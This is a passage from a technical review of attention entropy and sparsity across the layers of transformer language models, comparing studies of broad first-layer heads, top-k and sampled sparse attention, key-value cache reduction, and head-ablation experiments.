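| Study and model | Queries and scale | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: BERT-base | All queries, nats | Very broad heads, especially in layer 1 | — | 3.89 from the opening marker |
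| Vig and Belinkov: GPT-2 small | Most queries, first token left out | Many broad heads in the first two layers | Includes a sharp, far-reaching head | — |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues: several models | All queries, apparently 0 to 1 | 0.7–0.75, then an abrupt drop | 0.3–0.4 | Sharp with RoPE, broader in Bloom |
| Chen and colleagues: two Qwen3 models, LLaMA 3.2 1B | Last prompt token, 0 to 1 | Sharp fall | Gradual rise, then decline | Rise, then final drop |
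| Adeseye and colleagues: LLaMA 3.2 1B | Generated tokens, raw | 2.79, then 1.16 and 1.02 | 2.32–2.74 in layers 7–10 | 1.17–1.38 in layers 13, 14 and 16 |
| Adeseye and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B | Generated tokens, raw | Highest, 3.15 in layer 2 | — | Lowest, 0.84 in layer 25 |
| Adeseye and colleagues: Gemma 3 1B | Generated tokens, raw | — | Highest, 3.05 in layer 9; lowest, 1.31 in layer 18 | — |
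| Adeseye and colleagues: DeepSeek 1.5B | Generated tokens, raw | Lowest, 1.20 in layer 1 | Highest, 2.45 in layer 8 | — |
| Nishat and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens of the new grid, nats | 4–4.4 | — | Sharper than at the start |
| Nishat and colleagues: Qwen1.5-MoE | Tokens of the new grid, nats | 5.5–6, then a rapid fall | 2–3 | Further drop around layer 20 |

Broad attention in the first layer is the most consistent result. It appears in old and new models, with and without a causal mask, on every entropy scale and for every choice of query. It is a strong tendency rather than a rule, since Gemma 3 1B and the DeepSeek model are exceptions. Most of the recent profiles also show the steep drop in entropy soon afterwards.

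The results conflict most in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that entropy drops to a low level there, whereas in LLaMA 3.2 1B it rises almost back to its earlier level. Near the last layer, attention broadens in Bloom and sharpens in the two self-attention models that Nishat and colleagues measured, while Chen and colleagues find that entropy rises and then falls.

### Scale, queries or model

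Normalisation can explain why entropy curves differ in height, but hardly why they peak and dip at different layers. In most models, a query can attend to the same tokens in every layer, so dividing by ln n scales every layer's entropy equally and leaves the peaks and dips where they are. The exceptions are models such as gpt-oss, where some layers have a shorter attention window and therefore a lower maximum entropy.

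Differences in text length can have a large effect on comparisons of entropy between models. In the TruthfulQA study, LLaMA 3.2 1B and the DeepSeek model have similar raw entropies averaged over all layers, 1.81 and 1.90. But the average LLaMA answer had 360 tokens and the average DeepSeek answer only 26. Halfway through an average answer, counting the prompt, the LLaMA model could attend to about 226 tokens and the DeepSeek model to 29. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of the corresponding token count gives roughly 0.33 and 0.56, so the DeepSeek model's attention was much broader relative to the number of tokens available.

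Text length may also explain the higher starting values in the puzzle study. Qwen3-1.7B's entropy peaked at 3.15 nats on TruthfulQA but started at 4 to 4.4 on the puzzles. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs and a new grid, all 16 by 16, has 1,792 cells. If each cell is one token, 4.2 nats is a normalised entropy of about 0.56, close to the 0.58 or so that the same rough method as above gives for the TruthfulQA peak.

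The choice of query can change how entropy varies across layers, and the clearest evidence comes from BERT. Using the same model and texts, Clark and colleagues measured a single query instead of averaging over all queries, and found broad attention in the last layer that the average had not shown. The results for other layers changed little, so a single query can be representative in some layers but not in others.

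Chen and colleagues defend using only the last token partly by citing earlier work in which entropy rose smoothly along the text. A smooth rise would make the last value a stable summary, but an individual head's entropy can still vary considerably from one query to the next.

For LLaMA 3.2 1B, however, two studies found similar profiles. Chen and colleagues describe entropy that falls sharply, rises and declines in the middle layers, rises again late and drops at the end. The TruthfulQA values also fall from layer 1 to layer 3, rise until layer 8 and fall again until layer 14. Layer 15 is not among the five lowest, so its entropy must be higher than layer 14's and at least as high as layer 16's. That fits a small late rise followed by a drop or no change. The two studies used different texts and scales, and one used the base model while the other used the chat version.

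Both studies measured attention from the end of the text, since each token that a model generates is the last token in the context at that moment. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the rise in the middle layers is an accident of one dataset, but averaging over all queries might still flatten it. Neither study measured that average for this model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did average over all queries, but they used larger LLaMA models.

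Qwen3-1.7B appears in three of the studies, each with a different type of query. All three find broad attention near the start, and two clearly find sharp attention near the end. Chen and colleagues report a steep fall in entropy in the shallow layers, while Nishat and colleagues report it in the final layers. The choice of query could explain this difference, because the tokens of a grid may need information from many cells until late in the stack. But the texts and training also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the query choice is responsible.

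Differences between models explain at least part of the conflict. Adeseye and colleagues used the same questions and procedure for all four models, but found the peak in layer 1, 2, 8 or 9, depending on the model. The answers differed in length, but length can't move a peak to another layer if every layer processes the same tokens and keeps the same relative breadth. The DeepSeek result calls for some caution because it comes from contexts of only a few dozen tokens.

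Entropy can rise again in the middle layers without attention returning to the pattern found in the first layer. With 226 visible tokens, a head could give 60% of its weight to the first token, spread the rest evenly, and have an entropy of about 2.8 nats. That is close to the average in both layer 1 and layer 8 of LLaMA 3.2 1B. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, the early layers gave the first token little weight, while many heads in the middle layers gave it most of their weight. The raw entropies can't show whether the middle rise in LLaMA 3.2 1B comes from weaker attention to the first token or from a broader spread over the others. Separating the two would require the kind of correction that Vig and Belinkov made for GPT-2.

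### The opposite claim

The 2026 monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes the opposite trend, in which early layers tend to have more focused attention and later layers often have more distributed attention. It attributes this to "empirical studies" but names none there and gives no measurements. Its list of head types in BERT does cite an earlier analysis, but the entropies that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT show the reverse of the monograph's trend.

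Early attention can be local and still have high entropy, but the monograph may be treating local attention as if it were focused. It describes early heads as attending mostly to nearby tokens, with weights that fall off in a bell curve around the query. If that curve has a standard deviation of 10 tokens and a causal mask removes the half after the query, its entropy is about 3.0 nats. This is higher than the first-layer average in LLaMA 3.2 1B, which is the highest average of any layer in that model.

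A small minority of the measurements fit the monograph's claim, including the sharp attention in the DeepSeek model's first layer and the late broadening in Bloom. Neither model shows both halves of the trend, because Bloom starts out broad and the DeepSeek model peaks in layer 8 of 28.

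## How many tokens carry most of the weight

Engineers who run models on long texts need to know how many tokens a head could do without, which entropy does not measure, because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them for every new token it writes. Li (2026) reports in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* that Llama 3.1 8B reads about 16 gigabytes per generated token when the text has 128,000 tokens. Most layer-by-layer figures for top-k mass and coverage counts come from attempts to read fewer keys and values, and in nearly all of them the first layer differs from the rest.

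### Counts in the first layer and after it

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* compares layer 1 of Llama 3 8B with layer 16, halfway through the model's 32 layers. The researchers joined Wikipedia snippets into 50 texts of 4,000 tokens. For each of the 32 heads in a layer, they counted how many tokens the last query needed to reach 75% of its attention weight. The counts were small compared with 4,000, but layer 1 needed more tokens than layer 16 and was the least concentrated of all the layers. The entropy of the last query's attention, measured on 50 texts of 1,000 tokens, was also low in every layer compared with the maximum of 6.91 nats, and it dropped markedly after layer 1.

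Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SampleAttention*, set a stricter target of 95% and required every query in the text to meet it, not just the last. Their measure, the sparsity degree, is the largest share of the weight table that a model could drop under that condition. Since each query can keep a different set of tokens, this comes down to adding up the coverage counts. For a text of T tokens:

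sparsity degree = 1 − Σᵢ N₀.₉₅(i) / (T²/2)

In ChatGLM-6B (28 layers) and InternLM2-7B (32 layers), the sparsity degree was above 90% in most layers at every length tested, and lower in the first layer. These figures are averages over heads, which varied widely. On a text of 90,000 tokens, the sparsity degree was only 27.4% for one first-layer head and 99.8% for the most concentrated head. The average query in such a text can attend to about 45,000 tokens, so the head at 27.4% needed about 32,700 tokens and the head at 99.8% needed about 90.

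Microsoft researchers report a similar exception in *Kascade*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with inputs averaging 2,300 tokens. The top 256 tokens held 95% of the attention weight in almost all heads and layers, but attention was spread considerably more evenly in layer 0, the first layer.

In a much smaller model, attention is most concentrated in the middle layers. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens. The 64 highest-weighted positions held 90.6% of a query's attention weight on average. Their share was 100% in layer 2 and 99.8% in layer 3, but only 66% in the least concentrated layer. If 90.6% is the plain average of the six layers, the other three layers average about 93%.

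*RetrievalAttention* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a far longer prompt, a retrieval test of 100,000 tokens. While Llama 3 8B generated 20 tokens, the 1,000 tokens with the most weight held 89% of the total, averaged over all heads and layers. The remaining 11% was spread over 99,000 tokens, so a token in the top 1,000 had on average about 800 times the weight of one outside it.

The largest measured gap between the first layer and the others comes from Li, whose method samples tokens at random instead of selecting enough to cover a fixed share of the weight. A token's chance of selection rises with its weight, and the heaviest tokens are always included. The method enlarges the sample until a statistical bound shows that the head's output is accurate enough. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B read a median of 2.9% of the keys, or about 3,800, roughly ten times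 the median of the other layers. The number of keys varied even more between individual queries, by a factor of about 100 across layers, heads and generated tokens.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Three of these results use top-k mass, and their values appear similar. The last column gives the mass that the same number of tokens would receive if the last query's attention were uniform.

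| Study | Text length | k | Weight in the top k | Weight if attention were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquino-Michaels: 31M model | 512 | 64 | 90.6% | 12.5% |
| *Kascade*: Llama 3.1 8B | About 2,300 | 256 | 95% in almost all heads outside layer 0 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues: Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 1,000 | 89% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues kept only one token in a hundred, the strongest concentration relative to the length of the text. The ranking changes if we count tokens instead, because the 1,000 tokens they kept are almost twice as many as the small model could process in total.

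The choice of queries matters as well. The first 64 queries in a text can attend to at most 64 tokens, so their top-64 mass is always 100%. If Aquino-Michaels averaged over all 512 queries, a head with perfectly even attention would score 38% rather than 12.5%:

(64 + Σᵢ₌₆₅⁵¹² 64/i) / 512 ≈ 0.38

The 66% in the least concentrated layer is then less than twice the score of a head with no preference at all.

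Percentages of the text can also mislead when the length changes. Li's method read 443 keys on texts of 32,000 tokens and 601 on texts of 128,000, so the number of keys rose by more than a third while their share of the text fell from 1.35% to 0.46%. The number of tokens needed to cover 75% of the weight also can't be compared directly with the number needed to cover 95%.

These figures don't measure whether successive queries attend to the same tokens. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking the top 1,000 tokens for the first generated token and reusing that set for later ones. The average share of attention weight covered fell from 89% to 71%. So even if a few tokens cover most of the weight for one query, that doesn't mean the rest of the text can be dropped, because the next query may give significant weight to tokens that received little from the last.

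### A pyramid or a single step

*PyramidKV* (2024), a method for shrinking the key-value cache, is based on the idea that attention focuses on steadily fewer tokens in deeper layers. It allots cache space for many tokens in the early layers and for fewer in each later layer.

The counts above fit a single drop in the number of tokens better than a steady narrowing with depth. Kascade found that one layer out of 32 differed from the rest, and the attention entropy of Llama 3 8B fell mainly after layer 1. In the 31M model, the most concentrated layers are in the middle of the stack. Chen and colleagues measured a mid-stack rise in entropy in Qwen3 and LLaMA models, which is also hard to reconcile with steady narrowing.

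*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* fixed the total number of keys over all layers and compared an equal k for every layer with a k that rose linearly from the first layer to the last, the reverse of the pyramid. The rising k scored higher on RULER, a set of tests for long texts. This seems odd if the first layer needs the most tokens. One possible explanation is that extra keys help more in later layers. Going from 50 to 100 keys may be enough to cover the rest of a sharp head's weight, while a head that spreads its weight over thousands of tokens loses most of its tail either way. The paper did not test a falling k, so the result is evidence against equal shares more than against the pyramid.

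Layers also differ in how much their attention changes the vectors that pass through it. Kascade measures this for each attention block as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the block's input and output. Layer 0 scored highest, and the deeper layers scored much lower. By that measure, errors in late layers should do less harm, which would favour a pyramid even if late attention were no narrower than attention in the middle layers.

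### Cutting off the tail

The simplest way to test whether the tail matters is to remove it. In this test, known as oracle top-k, the researcher computes all the weights for each query, keeps the k largest, rescales them to sum to 1 and lets the model continue. This saves no time, because the researcher must still compute every score, but it rules out mistakes in choosing which tokens to keep.

On common benchmarks, models can score as well with a small fraction of the keys as with all of them. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* kept the same number of keys, k, in every layer of three Llama models and averaged their scores on a group of mostly multiple-choice tests, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Scores stopped improving by k = 15, and the most recent models needed only 10 keys to match full attention. The first layer's long tail seemed to make no difference on these tests.

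On RULER, the same approach gave the following scores out of 100 for a version of Llama 3 8B trained on long texts.

| Keys kept | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 61.3 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | — | 84.9 | 58.5 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

With two keys per query, the model got more than three quarters of the full score at each length. But at 131,072 tokens it did worse with 8,192 keys than with 2, even though 8,192 keys must hold more of the weight, so scores at that length don't simply rise with the weight retained.

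In the most extreme result, the model had to find a single item hidden in a prompt of one million tokens, and one key per query was enough. But this limit applied only when the model answered, after it had read the whole prompt with full attention. By then, the vector at each position already contained information from other tokens, so a query that attended to one key still drew indirectly on many tokens.

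Tasks differ widely in how many keys they need. The researchers measured the share of keys needed to reach 95% of the full RULER score and compared it with the average attention entropy over the first ten generated tokens. The effective numbers of tokens below assume natural logarithms.

| Task | Entropy | Effective tokens | Keys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one hidden item | 1.93 | 6.9 | 0.001% |
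| Tracking variables | 2.11 | 8.2 | 0.11% |
| Answering questions | 2.27 | 9.7 | 0.23% |
| Finding items among several | 2.33 | 10.3 | 0.27% |
| Counting words | 2.68 | 14.6 | 8.87% |

Entropy ranks the five tasks correctly by the number of keys they need, and its correlation with that number is 0.85, but it can't be used to estimate the number itself. Between the first task and the last, the effective number of tokens roughly doubles, while the share of keys needed grows almost 9,000-fold, to 8.87%. Even in a text of 8,000 tokens, that share is about 700 keys, far more than the 15 or so effective tokens calculated from the entropy.

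Counting words from a few tokens is hard because the evidence is spread throughout the text. Li found the same weakness in a RULER task that asks for the most common words in a long list. Switching from full attention to oracle top-k lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 27.8 points to 12.0, Qwen3-8B's from 86.0 to 44.4 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 74.8 to 34.4. On the other tasks Li compared, oracle top-k scored about as well as full attention.

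Results are more mixed for long chains of reasoning. Kascade keeps 10% of the tokens. To save work, it chooses them in only five layers, and the layers in between reuse those choices. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 70.4% with this method and 73.8% with full attention. For a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the figures were 47.9% and 50.4%. Kascade also made Qwen3-8B's answers about 10% longer and the Llama model's about 29% longer, so the accuracy figures understate the drawbacks of using fewer tokens.

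Kascade always uses full attention in layer 0 because the weights there are flat, but its main results don't show how much accuracy would drop without it. The short benchmarks suggest that a model can sometimes work with truncated attention in the first layer. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, give some reason for caution on longer texts. They tried a fast preselection step that discards most of the text before a finer search. They found that the shallow layers were more sensitive to its mistakes, and they turned it off for the first four of the components that choose tokens.

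### Why the output can change when most of the weight stays

A model can predict text less well even when it retains most of its attention weight. In Aquino-Michaels's small model, keeping only the top 64 positions preserved 90.6% of the weight but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 23%, from 37.3 to 46.0. The same cut in Qwen3-1.7B raised perplexity only from 11.52 to 11.57.

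Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that explains what retained weight can guarantee. If a query loses a share τ of its weight, and no value vector is longer than R, then without rescaling

‖change in output‖ ≤ τR

The bound compares the change with the longest value vector. The output itself can be much shorter, because value vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Li measured how much they cancel by comparing the output with a typical value length:

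M = √(Σⱼ αⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²)

In Llama 3.1 8B, on texts of 16,000 tokens, M was 3.6 times the length of the output vector for the median head and query, and 8.7 times at the 90th percentile. Suppose a cut removes 5% of the attention weight, and the average value vector of the removed tokens differs from that of the kept tokens by M. The output then shifts by 0.05M, according to an identity that Tzachristas and colleagues proved for rescaled weights. This shift is 18% of the output vector's length in the median case and 44% at the 90th percentile.

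Retained weight also understates the loss in heads that attend heavily to the first token. If a head gives that token 60% of its weight, keeping 90% of the total means losing a quarter of the weight on the other tokens. The first token's value vector often has a small norm, so the dropped tokens may have supplied much of the head's output.

Another reason is that top-k errors don't average out. Top-k always drops the tokens with small weights, so their combined contribution is lost. Li's sampling avoids this by letting each sampled low-weight token represent others like it. In head B from the earlier examples, nearly all of the output comes from 999 tokens that share 0.1 of the weight and have identical value vectors, so keeping only the top ten tokens loses most of the output. If the model instead used the first token and any nine of the others, and gave each of the nine a ninth of that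 0.1, it would recover the output exactly.

Real tails are less uniform, but Li's method still does better than oracle top-k. On the last 512 tokens of long books, oracle top-k raised perplexity by 4.8% to 11.5%, while Li's method, reading the same number of keys, changed it by at most 0.07%. Top-k retains the most attention weight possible for a given number of keys, so Li's method did better without retaining more weight.

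Such changes don't always show up in test scores. On 100 long-text questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher with oracle top-k, which kept about 6% of the keys, than with full attention, though the difference was well within chance. But only 61% of its answers with oracle top-k matched its full-attention answers word for word, compared with 91% for Li's method.

Predicting which tokens matter adds another source of error, though a wrong prediction often loses little weight. The LongCat models use a small trained component, called an indexer, to choose 2,048 tokens for each query. Zan and colleagues examined four layers on one sample of about 6,000 tokens. The chosen sets shared only 56% to 66% of their tokens with the true top 2,048 but held 95% to 98% of the full attention weight. Overlap counts every token equally, and most of the tokens that differed between the sets had almost no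 weight.

These coverage figures are less impressive than they seem. A random set of 2,048 tokens, a third of that sample, would already overlap with the true set by about 34%. The researchers also averaged the weights over heads before measuring coverage, so an individual head could lose much more than 5%.

Zan and colleagues found that in texts of 8,192 tokens, neighbouring layers shared only 57% of their top 2,048 tokens, yet using a neighbour's set preserved 93% of a layer's attention weight. When they made pairs of layers share a single selection without further training, accuracy on a line-retrieval task fell to 70% at 128,000 tokens. Training the indexer, which selects the tokens, to serve both layers raised accuracy to 96%. The 93% figure may not hold at 128,000 tokens, because 2,048 tokens is less than 2% of a text that long, compared with a quarter of the shorter one.

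Even a correct choice of tokens can fail if the model has adapted to a different kind of attention. Aquino-Michaels trained a second version of the small model with learned soft masks, which reduce attention weights without removing them. A selector learned to identify the top 64 positions about equally well in both versions (F1 scores of 0.84 for the ordinary model and 0.80 for the masked one). When attention was restricted to the selected positions, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 48.6, while the masked model's perplexity rose from about 49 to 601.6.

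## What broad heads in the first layers do

If a query can attend to n tokens and a head weights them all evenly, the head's output is the plain average of their value vectors:

outputᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

In the first layer, no attention has yet moved information between tokens, so each value vector reflects only the token at its own position. Models such as GPT-2 also add the position itself to this vector. In models with RoPE, position affects only queries and keys, so the average depends only on how often each token occurs. With fₜ for token t's share of the visible text:

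output = Σₜ fₜ vₜ

A perfectly even first-layer head in such a model produces the same output at the full stop of "The dog bit the man." as at the full stop of "The man bit the dog.", because its output reflects which words the text contains but not their order.

### What an average keeps

Averaging also makes the output short. Suppose the value vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, so that the dot products between them average out to zero. Then

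‖(1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ‖² = (1/n²) (Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖² + Σⱼ≠ₘ vⱼ · vₘ) ≈ n/n² = 1/n

The average over n tokens has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 tokens, 0.05 for 400 and 0.01 for 10,000. A single word in a 400-token text contributes a vector of length 0.0025.

Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common much better than what differs between them. If the dot product between two different value vectors averages ρ instead of zero, the squared length of their average over n tokens becomes 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the average over 400 tokens has length 0.11, and it stays above 0.1 however long the text gets. A broad head is therefore well suited to detecting properties that many words share weakly, such as the language or topic of a text, but poorly suited to finding a name that occurs once.

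In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), Chi, Fan and colleagues derived the same shrinkage for a transformer with random weights and no position embeddings. The scores in such a model have a variance of only about 0.008, so softmax gives nearly even weights, and the variance of the attention output at position m falls as 1/m. When the researchers trained such a model on web text, its lowest layer still had nearly even attention and shrinking outputs, but the higher layers did not follow this pattern.

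The shrinkage can be useful because the length of the output vector indicates how far into the text a token is. Chi and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate token positions from the vectors of a frozen random model, and it did much better than guessing the middle. The signal weakens further into the text, because 1/√n falls by 0.09 between positions 10 and 20 but by only 0.0006 between positions 400 and 410.

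### A running summary in GPT-2

*Positional kernels of attention heads* separates the effect of position on each head's attention in GPT-2 small from the effect of content. For the first layer, this means working out how a head would spread its weight if every position held the same token. Three of the 12 first-layer heads favour roughly the last five tokens, seven have weights that decay slowly with distance, and two spread their weight almost evenly.

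Six of the slowly decaying heads have almost the same decay, over about 50 tokens. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, their combined output approximates an unordered collection of the previous 50 tokens. Slow decay also limits how much the output shrinks. With unequal weights, the expected squared length of the output is Σⱼ αⱼ², so if the weights fall by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the length settles at about 0.1 as the text gets longer.

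The first feed-forward network, which has 3,072 neurons, takes this summary as input. Each earlier token pushes a neuron up or down by an amount that depends on the token and how recent it is. *Positional kernels of attention heads* identifies about 100 neurons that some tokens push especially strongly, most of which correspond to a topic, a language or a sentiment. British spellings push one of these neurons up, and American spellings push it down. In another, opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, so the sum indicates whether a bracket is still open.

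These results come mostly from the model's weights and rely on an approximation that can be off by up to 25% for two of the six heads, even on ordinary prose. They show which properties of the text the neurons can detect, but not how much GPT-2's predictions depend on them.

### Removing broad heads

Chen and colleagues argue that high-entropy heads are hubs where a model combines meaning from across the text. To test this, they disabled the four heads in Qwen3-0.6B that stayed broad on all 11 tasks. For comparison, they disabled the three heads that stayed sharp, and four sets of three or four random heads.

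| Task | Full model | Without four high-entropy heads | Without three low-entropy heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27 | 5 | 25 | 20–25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32 | 7 | 29 | 27–37 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18 | 46 | 45.5–50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
| RULER retrieval | 81 | 69 | 80 | 72–84 |

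The drop in mathematics is far too large to be chance. With 100 questions, the number per task in the entropy measurements, a score of 27% has a standard error of about 4 points. Many of the differences among the other columns are no larger than that.

The random sets are poor controls, however. Chen and colleagues describe two of them as matching the high-entropy set in layers and number of heads, but neither contains a head from layer 1, where three of the four high-entropy heads are. One has three heads from layer 4 and one from layer 21, and the other has three from layer 2 and one from layer 10. Only one head in the four random sets comes from layer 1, and removing it together with two heads from later layers did not change the GSM8K score.

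One of the random sets includes head 6 of layer 2, one of the four high-entropy heads. Removing it along with three others left MATH-500 at 24 and GSM8K at 32, so the collapse probably depends on the other three high-entropy heads, which are all in layer 1. But those three differ from the controls in both entropy and depth. Removing any three heads from layer 1 might do similar damage, since every later layer builds on its output. Disabling three of the sharper heads in layer 1 would help separate the two explanations.

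Another experiment in the same paper does compare heads within a layer. Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer models with 573 million parameters, in which two heads of one layer ran a second time on the updated vectors. Perplexity was 23.97 without repetition. Repeating the two broadest heads in layer 2 lowered it to 23.45, and repeating the two sharpest lowered it to 23.50, about nine tenths of the gain. The gap was wider in layer 16, where perplexity was 23.50 with the broadest heads repeated and 23.80 with the sharpest. Each figure comes from a single training run, but there is little sign in them that broad heads are especially valuable in an early layer.

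It is also doubtful that the heads removed from Qwen3-0.6B were simple averagers. The threshold for removal was a normalised entropy of 0.5, which corresponds to only about nine effective tokens in a short problem. Chen and colleagues describe these heads as spreading their attention selectively over relevant tokens across the prompt. By contrast, every layer-1 head in a model they trained from scratch stayed close to maximum entropy throughout training.

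Accuracy fell by about 80% on the two sets of mathematics problems, which average fewer than 90 tokens, and by 15% on the retrieval task, which averages about 3,050. If the heads mainly collected information from distant text, accuracy should have fallen most on the long tasks. One possible reason, based on the averaging calculation, is that there is less to lose in longer text, since the average of 80 unrelated unit vectors has length 0.11 and the average of 3,050 has length 0.02. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of reasoning steps, either of which could explain the gap.

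### Giving the first layer a shorter window

Another experiment, by some of the same researchers, suggests that the first layer can do without distant tokens. In *ConSA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to select which of their 28 layers should keep full attention and which should use a sliding window of the most recent 512 tokens. All layers started with full attention, and a penalty pushed a set share of them to switch while the model continued to learn to predict text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

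The first layer always ended up with windowed attention instead of full attention, even when only 7 of the smaller model's 28 layers had to switch. The layers that kept full attention longest were in the middle of the stack. Yet the first layer's attention was nearly uniform over the 1,500-token texts that the researchers inspected, and it barely changed between answering questions and summarising a report.

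With perfectly even weights, a query at position 8,000 puts only 6.4% of its attention on the last 512 tokens, so a window limited to those tokens discards almost all of the attention mass. But if the text has a consistent topic and language, an average over 512 tokens estimates them nearly as well as an average over 8,000, just as a poll estimates a population's opinion from a sample. When the topic changes, the recent tokens may even predict the next word better than the full text does.

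The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than the choice of layers. After setting the windows, the researchers trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, which gave the weights time to adapt. Most benchmark questions also fit inside 512 tokens, so the windowed heads could attend to the same tokens as before. The exceptions were two Chinese text-generation tasks. On these, the best version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with windows on half the heads in every layer, scored 36.9, compared with 39.4 for full attention.

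### Replacing even attention with local attention

Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, altered broad heads in the first two layers of seven models without retraining. They replaced the attention weights of the most uniform 10% of heads with those of the most local head in the same layer, or with an average from several local heads. Each altered head kept its own value vectors, so it still contributed its own kind of information but drew it from nearby tokens.

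Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose in all seven models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The largest single gain was Qwen2.5-7B's on TruthfulQA, from 51.2% to 54.6%. Some scores fell; Llama 2 7B's, for example, dropped from 50.8% to 49.5% on a test of common sense. Altering more than 10% of the heads generally lowered accuracy again.

Luo and colleagues think that uniform attention contributes to false answers because it doesn't focus on relevant context. They also tried replacing the uniform weights with those of "scattered" heads, which favour particular earlier tokens that need not be nearby. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 53.2% on TruthfulQA and 51.7% on a logic test. Local weights gave 52.5% and 51.0% in the same set of experiments, so the gain may come from disturbing a few redundant heads rather than from local attention itself.

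The reverse change, giving the most local heads uniform weights, severely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.2% to 7.5% on GSM8K and answered no TruthfulQA questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B fell less on GSM8K, from 88.1% to 64.5%. In a masking test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing a few uniform heads made little difference and sometimes helped, while removing even one local head clearly reduced accuracy.

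### Why the interventions give different answers

Removing a head deletes everything it contributes, including the topic information that averaging preserves well. With a shorter attention window or different attention weights, the head still passes on value vectors. To calculate the difference, suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 400 tokens and each value vector has length 1, with a component of 0.3 in a shared "topic" direction and the rest in unrelated directions.

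| Change to the head | Topic component of the output | Length of the change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Average only the last 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Keep any 10 tokens and rescale | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attend only to the previous token | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Remove the head | 0 | 0.30 |

Narrowing the window hardly changes the output. Keeping only the top 10 tokens, as in top-k truncation, changes the output as much as removing the head does, but it leaves the topic component intact and adds noise from individual words. A model could therefore tolerate either change in its first layer and still fail when the head is removed.

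Attending only to the previous token causes the largest change, so this calculation can't explain why *ART*'s replacement was harmless. Redundancy is a more likely reason. Changing a tenth of the heads leaves the rest unchanged, and if several of those carry similar averages, later layers can still get the topic from them. Accuracy dropped when more heads were changed, which is consistent with this explanation.

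Both masking tests removed broad heads outright, so their results still conflict to some extent. In Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers removed 3 of the 16 heads in layer 1, a larger share than the 10% that worked best for Luo and colleagues. The model was also less than a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-7B and may have had fewer spare heads. Luo and colleagues ranked the heads within a layer by how evenly they spread their attention, whereas the Qwen3-0.6B researchers chose heads with an entropy above 0.5, which includes heads that are selective among several tokens.

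### Sharp heads that join pieces of words

The damage from altering local heads makes sense if the first layers also have to put words back together. A tokenizer often splits a word into pieces that mean little on their own, and rebuilding the word depends on which pieces are adjacent. An average over the whole text loses that information.

GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used only the model's weights to find first-layer heads that link such pieces. They broke each attention score into six terms. One depends only on the two tokens, others depend only on position, and the rest combine token and position.

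When the current token is "iens", the token term in head 7 is highest for "sap" and second highest for "Al", as in "Aliens", out of all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary. The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, head 7 was the best of the 12 at ranking common two-token sequences above others, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Two other heads scored about 0.8, and several scored below 0.5, including one that mostly matches a token with earlier copies of itself.

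The position terms in head 7 favour the nearest tokens, so a "sap" directly before "iens" gets much more weight than one 200 tokens back. Kamoda and colleagues confirmed that the head concentrates on the closest positions in real text. *Positional kernels of attention heads* independently lists head 7 as one of the three local heads in the layer. Most of the other heads are broad, so the layer's average entropy is high and doesn't reveal the local ones.

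### Does early processing depend on nearby text?

The broad heads in the first layer draw on distant tokens, but this doesn't establish how much those tokens change the vectors. In *Fact Finding*, a series on how models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed up on Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) by testing whether early layers mainly process nearby text. They ran a model on long passages, then on only the last few tokens of each passage, and compared the residual stream at the final token. They subtracted the mean vector before taking the cosine similarity, because all tokens share a large common component that would make any two vectors look alike.

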